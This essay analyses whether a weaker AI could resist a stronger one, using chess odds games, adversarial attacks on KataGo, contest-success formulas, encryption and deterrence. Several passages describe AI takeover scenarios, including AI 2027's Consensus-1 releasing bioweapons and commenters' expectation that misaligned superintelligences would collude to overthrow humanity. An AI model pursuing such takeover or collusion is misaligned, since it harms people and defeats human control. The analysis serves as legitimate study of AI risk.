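Drawing a chess game takes much less skill than winning one. The Stockfish project scales its evaluations so that an advantage of one pawn means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. An evaluation of zero means a draw is almost certain. The weaker side can therefore make small mistakes without losing. Even if the stronger side sees much further ahead, it wins only if its opponent's mistakes add up to a decisive advantage.

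Checkers is the extreme case. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the work had begun 18 years earlier. A program that follows the proof can't lose to any opponent, however intelligent, and it doesn't need to be intelligent enough to find the proof itself. A latecomer could copy the proof from the incumbent, and then no amount of extra compute would let the incumbent win.

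A solved game protects the weaker side only if the solution is a draw. Connect Four is also solved, but the first player can always win. If an incumbent moved first and played perfectly, a latecomer that knew the complete solution would still lose.

Nobody has solved chess, but the high draw rates suggest that it is a draw with perfect play. Stockfish's developers report that the best programs now draw nearly 100 per cent of games against each other from balanced positions, especially when they have plenty of time. To get more decisive games, testers start from positions that favour one side and have the programs swap sides after each game. In one pair of tests in *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 was 72 Elo ahead of Stockfish 14 from balanced openings and 164 ahead from unbalanced ones, with the same amount of time. The same difference in skill therefore affects results more when the starting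 position is close to a win for one side.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one of its pieces. These games measure how much missing material greater skill can make up for, which would matter if a latecomer were less intelligent than the incumbent but had more of something else, such as government support.

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by the AlphaZero method. Several people working independently of the main project have adapted it to play without a knight, a rook or a queen. In fast games, the adapted versions have beaten some of the best players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. In both matches, each player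 had three minutes plus two seconds per move. He drew the match against Leela without its queen, though that match was played at an even faster speed.

People do much better with more time. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the result of eight slow games in which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, playing Leela with an extra knight, won two, lost one and drew five. In the same discussion, Kaufman reports that Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 in fast games with the same advantage. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that another grandmaster, Liang, won one, drew seven and lost six of fourteen games with an extra knight. All six losses came in the ten fastest games.

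The largest test at a slow time control was in November 2025, when players at a club in Jerusalem had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents ranged from strong club players to an international master. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one graphics card. In a Stockfish analysis, every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, while some who lost had reached 92 per cent.

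The report estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2,400 (international master level) would be an even match for Leela playing without a rook, and a human rated about 2,600 (strong grandmaster level) would be an even match for Leela playing without a knight. It compares the slow rook games with fast ones against the world's top fifty players and finds that having more time improved people's play by about 600 Elo. The material advantage needed to offset a gap in intelligence therefore depends heavily on how long the less intelligent side has to think.

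Leela keeps the position complicated. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his own computers, explains that a player who is behind should avoid equal exchanges, since it is better to have eight pieces against nine than four against five. This gives the human more chances to make mistakes. Once the human loses a piece, most of the handicap is gone, and Leela wins because it is the stronger player.

At larger handicaps, greater intelligence is no longer enough to guarantee a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win a match against a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Players could choose fast games of about three minutes each. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, won the prize, by 20–14. But the handicap was large enough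 that players found it fairly easy to draw individual games, because Leela would usually repeat moves if it was still far behind. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute of playing time.

These results come from a much larger gap in skill than a moderate lead in compute would produce. Thompson and colleagues put Stockfish 13 at 3,547 Elo, roughly 950 points above the human who would have an even chance in slow games with an extra knight. Sixteen times as much thinking time gained Stockfish 14 about 120 points against itself. The gains shrink as thinking time increases, but even if they held steady at that rate, a 950-point gap would require several billion times the compute. This estimate is rough because computer and human ratings are on different scales. Still, an incumbent with ten times the compute of an otherwise equal chess program could not expect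 to win after giving up a knight.

### Blind spots in Go

A more intelligent player can also lose to a specific trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, though they did not play Go well themselves. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

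Elo ratings can't describe results where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. They assume that if the first two are true, A beats C even more often than it beats B. Jones mentions rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails completely, and the attacks on KataGo show that it can also fail in Go.

Defences have only partly worked. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the weakness remained after KataGo had trained against their attack. In later work on Go programs, training usually stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but a newly trained attacker could still win.

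The attackers needed many practice games against KataGo to find its weakness. A latecomer with a copy of the incumbent's program could do the same, even if it were less intelligent than the incumbent. But two AIs with the same design would probably have the same blind spots, and the incumbent could search for them with ten times as much compute. The latecomer's best chance might be to use a different design that performs almost as well, so that a flaw the incumbent found in itself would not also be a flaw in the latecomer.

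## When being smarter is enough to win between technological equals

A large lead in ability might settle a conflict between two AIs at once or hardly matter, because the conflict has no fixed rules that turn better moves into wins, as a board game does. Economists who study wars, lawsuits and election campaigns use a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' resources into their chances of winning.

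### From a lead to a chance of winning

The most common version is

*p* = *x*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*x*<sup>*m*</sup> + *y*<sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *x* is the incumbent's compute, *y* is the latecomer's, and *p* is the incumbent's chance of winning. The exponent *m* sets how decisive a lead is. The incumbent's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are (*x*/*y*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so only the ratio of compute matters, not the total.

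Many contests favour the defender. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, allow for this by multiplying each side's term by a constant. The table gives an incumbent's chances of winning when it has ten times the latecomer's compute, first without a defensive advantage and then with the latecomer's term multiplied by ten.

| *m* | Incumbent's chance, no defensive advantage | Incumbent's chance, tenfold defensive advantage |
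|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

The more luck affects the outcome, the lower *m* is. In one derivation that Jia and Skaperdas describe, each side's performance is its resources multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. If the random numbers vary widely, the weaker side often wins. The two sides' chances become equal, regardless of their resources, as *m* falls towards zero, while the stronger side becomes certain to win as *m* rises without limit.

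Games give some idea of realistic values of *m*. Dividing the Elo gain from ten times the compute by 400 gives an *m* of 1.25 for Hex and 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. In chess, *m* depends on how one treats draws. In Komodo's slowest match against itself, the Elo gain implies an *m* of 0.42, but counting only decisive games gives 2.1.

Nobody has measured *m* for a contest between superintelligences. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thinks the formula suits battles on open ground where both sides have full information. Where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor or the victor gets tired, he prefers a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides:

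*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *y*)</sup>)

where *k* plays the role of *m*. With this formula, a side that commits nothing to the fight still has some chance. But if both sides double their compute, the difference doubles too, and the stronger side's odds are squared. If *k* stayed the same, the latecomer's position would get worse as both sides grew, even at a fixed compute ratio.

### Why a small lead might be enough

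Hutter suggests in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that among agents close to the theoretical maximum of intelligence, a tiny lead might decide which survive or hold power. He compares this to winner-take-all sports decided by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak. Sprinters run in separate lanes and can't obstruct each other, whereas a latecomer can spend all its effort obstructing the incumbent.

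Gwern argues more broadly in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages can have large effects. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue. Small advantages also multiply when a result depends on several factors. If a project's output is the product of ten factors and one side is 10 per cent better at each, its output is 2.6 times as high.

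Repetition has a similar effect. Gwern calculates that a chess program with a 94 per cent chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The same arithmetic helps an incumbent even when *m* is low. With ten times the compute and an *m* of 0.3, an incumbent wins 67 per cent of battles, but its chance of winning most of 101 battles is above 99.9 per cent. This assumes that the battles are independent. If the latecomer learned from its defeats, or found one flaw that decided many battles at once, the incumbent would be less certain to win most of them.

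Winners can also use what they capture in the next fight. Hirshleifer (2000) concludes in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that this makes one side likely to dominate in the long run unless force is relatively indecisive, meaning that *m* is low. His earlier paper *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that rivals with no ruler above them can coexist only if force is indecisive enough and each has enough income to survive.

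Another argument is that an attacker can choose where to fight. If the incumbent can take over by winning in just one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, the latecomer's strength in other domains won't prevent this. A latecomer with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding out in each of five such domains would have only a 59 per cent chance of holding out in all of them.

This claim is true almost by definition, because it assumes that one domain is enough. Cannons made castles useless, but they didn't make every war easy to win. A plague could kill the latecomer's human allies and leave its data centres running, at least for a while. Hacking comes closer to being enough, since it could take over the data centres.

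### Defence when nobody can invent anything new

A technology ceiling helps defenders by ruling out surprise inventions. The latecomer knows every important kind of weapon and can prepare for each. But the incumbent has the best possible weapons, and if the best attack beats the best defence, no later invention will save the defender. Nuclear missiles show that the best available defence may be poor. Countries that fear them rely mainly on the threat of retaliation, because they can't count on shooting down every missile.

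In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin expects defence to win in software. He argues that an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find many bugs at first, but once everybody has one, developers can run it before they release a program, leaving attackers nothing to exploit. He expects some bugs to remain where people's intentions are too complicated to specify, and in programs where security matters little. He thinks neither exception covers a program that controls a life-support system. The same should hold for the software that guards a latecomer's data centre.

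Since the incumbent can search a program for flaws more thoroughly than its developer can, Buterin's argument is strongest when the developer can be sure that none remain, either because the program is small enough to check completely or because the developer can prove it correct. The hardware must also be sound, and Buterin wants factories to make chips that are easy to verify. The latecomer would probably have to make its own chips, or at least inspect every one it bought.

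### A key that nobody can guess

Encryption is the clearest example of a defence that a more intelligent attacker may be unable to beat. Modern ciphers often use a key of 256 bits, a secret string of 256 ones and zeros. Suppose the incumbent intercepts an encrypted message and has no better method than trying every key:

1. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, or 1.3 × 10³⁴ joules a year.
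2. At Landauer's limit, an operation that erases one bit at room temperature takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
3. A year of the Sun's entire output therefore pays for about 4.4 × 10⁵⁴ bit operations, or roughly 2¹⁸¹.
4. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷.
5. Even if testing a key took only one bit operation, testing them all would take about 3 × 10²² years, which is two trillion times the age of the universe.

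The latecomer could encrypt the message on a phone. A billion times the latecomer's compute would offset only 30 bits of the key, since 2³⁰ is about a billion.

A reversible computer could test more keys with the same energy, but to finish in a year it would have to beat Landauer's limit by a factor of more than 10²².

Quantum computers are a more serious threat. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. But the method runs poorly in parallel, since a million machines finish only a thousand times sooner than one. If each machine performed a billion steps a second, a trillion machines would still need about 10¹⁶ years. The latecomer could also easily switch to a 512-bit key, which would raise the quantum search to about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

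An attacker might instead find a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has proved that the usual ciphers have none, and researchers have recently disproved several famous assumptions about which problems are hard. At the technology ceiling, both AIs would presumably know the best shortcuts and avoid the ciphers those shortcuts break. The one-time pad is secure whatever anyone discovers. It combines the message with a random key of the same length that is used only once, so every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. But the sender and receiver must already share a very long key.

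Attackers usually get around the cipher by stealing keys or exploiting bugs, as in Gwern's examples from the US National Security Agency. Ingenuity helps with such attacks, so the incumbent's intelligence could still matter a lot even when the encryption is unbreakable.

### Other defences that intelligence can't easily beat

Few physical defences favour the defender as strongly as encryption does, but some depend very little on how clever the attacker is.

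For example, if both AIs have the fastest spacecraft that physics allows, even a smarter pursuer can't catch a ship that left the solar system first while both keep going. But the first ship would eventually have to slow down to build anything.

Clean air is a partial example. Buterin estimates that better filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by three, and stronger immune defences by one and a half. Together that is a factor of about 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. A filter works equally well against a natural germ and one designed by a superintelligence, but a designer who knew about the filters could choose another weapon. Buterin concedes that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks it's easier to see how people could defend against those.

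Human judgement offers much less protection. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) discusses a paper in which AI out-persuaded people in one specific situation, and notes that the human level had been the only intuitively compelling limit on persuasion. Buterin proposes giving people loyal AI advisers that run on their own devices, so that a persuader faces a person together with an AI slightly less intelligent than the persuader. An aligned latecomer could supply such advisers, but whether they would be good enough again depends on *m*.

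### Could the second-best AI hold out?

Buterin's essay responds to *AI 2027*, the forecast that Kokotajlo helped to write. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same forecast includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

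He adds that good defences would fail unless three conditions held:

- Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security.
- Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once.
- It must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

In his comments on the essay, Kokotajlo agrees that a rival aligned superintelligence, working with a technology company, could prepare against any particular plan in time. He doubts such a rival would exist, because he expects power to have become too concentrated by then. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back more than three months. Tom Davidson is less worried than Kokotajlo about a six-month lead, because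 the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build.

Reaching the technology ceiling would remove part of this disagreement, because a six-month delay is largely a gap in technology. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, six months amounts to a factor of about three, or far more if AIs are improving themselves rapidly. Kokotajlo's worry that the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed would still apply at the ceiling. Davidson's point about slow construction would also still apply, but the slowness would help the latecomer less, because an incumbent that had held most of the world's hardware for years would already have built what it needed.

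Abram Demski, another commenter, objects that in *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could refuse to develop any defence that threatened its plans, or deliver a poor version. An independent latecomer that had reached the technology ceiling could design the defences itself, but it would still need factories to make them.

### Conquest, survival and deterrence

The lead the incumbent needs depends on its goal. To conquer the latecomer, it has to destroy or capture every copy. Suppose the latecomer divides its compute equally among ten sites, and the incumbent attacks all ten at once with its own compute divided equally, so the compute ratio at each site equals the overall ratio. With a ratio of ten and an *m* of 1, the incumbent has a 91 per cent chance at each site but only a 39 per cent chance of taking all ten.

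| *m* | Ratio needed for a 90% chance of taking one site | Ratio needed for a 90% chance of taking all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 3.8 million |
| 1 | 9 | 94 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The table assumes that results at different sites are independent. If all ten sites ran the same flawed software, one discovery might give the incumbent all of them. If the sites couldn't help each other, the incumbent could attack them one at a time with all its compute, which would be a hundred times the compute at each site. With an *m* of 1, its chance of taking all ten would rise to 91 per cent. The latecomer therefore has good reason to hide its sites and run different software at each.

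A latecomer that only wants to survive can settle for a stalemate. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a formula that allows for this by adding a constant *s* to the denominator:

*p* = *x*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*s* + *x*<sup>*m*</sup> + *y*<sup>*m*</sup>)

If *x* is 10, *y* is 1, *m* is 1 and *s* is 10, the incumbent wins 48 per cent of the time, the latecomer wins 5 per cent, and the rest are stalemates. The incumbent's odds of winning a decisive contest are still ten to one, but the latecomer survives slightly more than half the time. But if the incumbent could attack again every year with the same chances, the latecomer would have less than a 4 per cent chance of avoiding defeat for five years, unless it won outright before then.

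To deter an attack, the latecomer only needs to ensure that the incumbent would lose resources on average by attacking. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) assumes that the winner of a fight ends up with both sides' resources. An incumbent with ten times the latecomer's resources would then risk ten units to win one, so it would need odds better than ten to one to gain on average. The contest function gives it odds of 10<sup>*m*</sup> to one. The incumbent therefore gains on average by attacking if *m* is above 1 (a "rich-rewarding" contest, in the paper's terms) and loses on average if *m* is below 1 (a "poor-rewarding" contest), whatever the size of its lead.

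The incumbent would rarely have to stake everything on one attack. If it lost only one unit when an attack failed, it would break even with a 50% chance of success. To deter it, the latecomer must be able to make failure more damaging, for example by destroying some of the incumbent's power stations in return. Buterin relies on deterrence when he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position. Trager (2024) finds in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that strong defences let states deter attacks with few resources, and that states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage.

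Deterrence could still fail if the incumbent expected the latecomer to grow faster. The incumbent might then fight on bad terms now to avoid fighting on worse terms later.

### What intelligence adds to machines and energy

An incumbent with ten times the compute needs roughly ten times the electricity to run it, and probably owns more factories, robots and sensors. Kokotajlo says of the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* that "they are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". If such an AI won, its victory would not show that its intelligence was decisive.

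A gambling game can separate the two advantages. The loser of each round gives the winner one counter, and play continues until one side has them all. The table shows how often the latecomer wins, depending on who has more counters and who is better at the game.

| Incumbent's counters | Latecomer's counters | Incumbent's chance in each round | How often the latecomer wins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
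| 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 2/3 | 1 in 1,025 |
| 10 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 in 2,047 |

In this game, being better in each round matters much more than having ten times as many counters, because the contest usually consists of many small rounds. If both sides staked everything on a single round, a latecomer facing a more skilful incumbent would win one time in three.

Numbers matter more in some physical battles. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) describes two laws of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. The square law applies when every fighter can fire at any enemy, so each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies. An army's strength is then its fighters' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. A latecomer would need drones that were each a hundred times as effective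 to match an incumbent with ten times as many. Better tactics that doubled the effectiveness of the incumbent's drones would help it only as much as having 41 per cent more of them. Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by number, so doubling either has the same effect.

The historical evidence is mixed. Hwang reports that Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and found that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently. Germany still lost the war. Hwang also discusses the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that how modern armies use their forces can sometimes make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

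One way to isolate the effect of intelligence between two AIs is to imagine that the latecomer has as many drones, factories and power stations as the incumbent, but still only a tenth of the compute. The incumbent would no longer win by numbers, and it still couldn't break good encryption, but it would keep its advantage in searching for software flaws, coordinating its forces and inventing plans. The games with handicaps showed that greater skill can also make up for missing material, but the skill gaps in those games were much larger than the one that ten times the compute would produce.

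The two kinds of advantage are also hard to separate over time. A more intelligent side can use trade, persuasion and investment to gain more factories. The other side can also seize compute. Each data centre the latecomer captured would make it more intelligent and the incumbent less so, whereas capturing a factory or power station would not.

### Dividing the resources instead of fighting

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. Hutter observes that economic competition has mostly replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Two AIs might reason the same way and divide the world's resources between them.

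Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and the winner would take the rest. With a ratio of ten and an *m* of 1, the incumbent expects to get 73 per cent of the original total and the latecomer 7 per cent. Any peaceful division that gave the latecomer between 7 and 27 per cent would therefore be better for both. If *m* were 3, the latecomer would expect almost nothing from a war, but the incumbent could give up to 20 per cent away and be no worse off than if it fought.

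The weaker side may also give in without losing everything. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper gives an example where one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. Under the formula based on differences, with *k* at 0.04, the first side spends about 66 on the contest, while the second spends nothing and still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize. He explains that even an unopposed victor must use resources to find and take every last possession. Under the formula based on ratios, neither peace nor surrender is stable, because the smallest effort wins everything against an opponent that commits nothing.

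A deal is harder to reach if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the incumbent is 99.9 per cent sure of victory and the latecomer thinks its own chance is 50 per cent, the incumbent demands at least 80 per cent of the total and the latecomer at least 40. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) studies when one side can guarantee peace by offering a transfer, even though the sides' relative strength is uncertain. Reaching the technology ceiling would remove some of the uncertainty, since each AI would know what weapons the other could build. But neither would know how many weapons the other had hidden or what it planned.

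Each side also has to believe that the other will keep its word. Grossman (2003), in *Choosing Between Peace and War*, argues that a credible settlement depends partly on whether the sides can divide what they are fighting over and on the fortifications and counterattacks an attacker would face. Strong defences would therefore make the incumbent's promises more believable, because the incumbent would still lose a lot by breaking them.

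In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argues that ordinary humans could never make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't enforce it and any tools the AI gave them for checking its behaviour would contain flaws they couldn't see. A superintelligent latecomer could build its own tools, but it would still have to worry that a more intelligent incumbent could fool them.

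Peace between AIs may not be good for people. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. The commenter GideonF replies that one of three such AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of all future resources, though Finnveden doubts that humans would credibly offer so much.

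An aligned latecomer could bargain on people's behalf, and a small share might be enough for them. One-eleventh of the Sun's output is nearly two trillion times the power humanity uses today.
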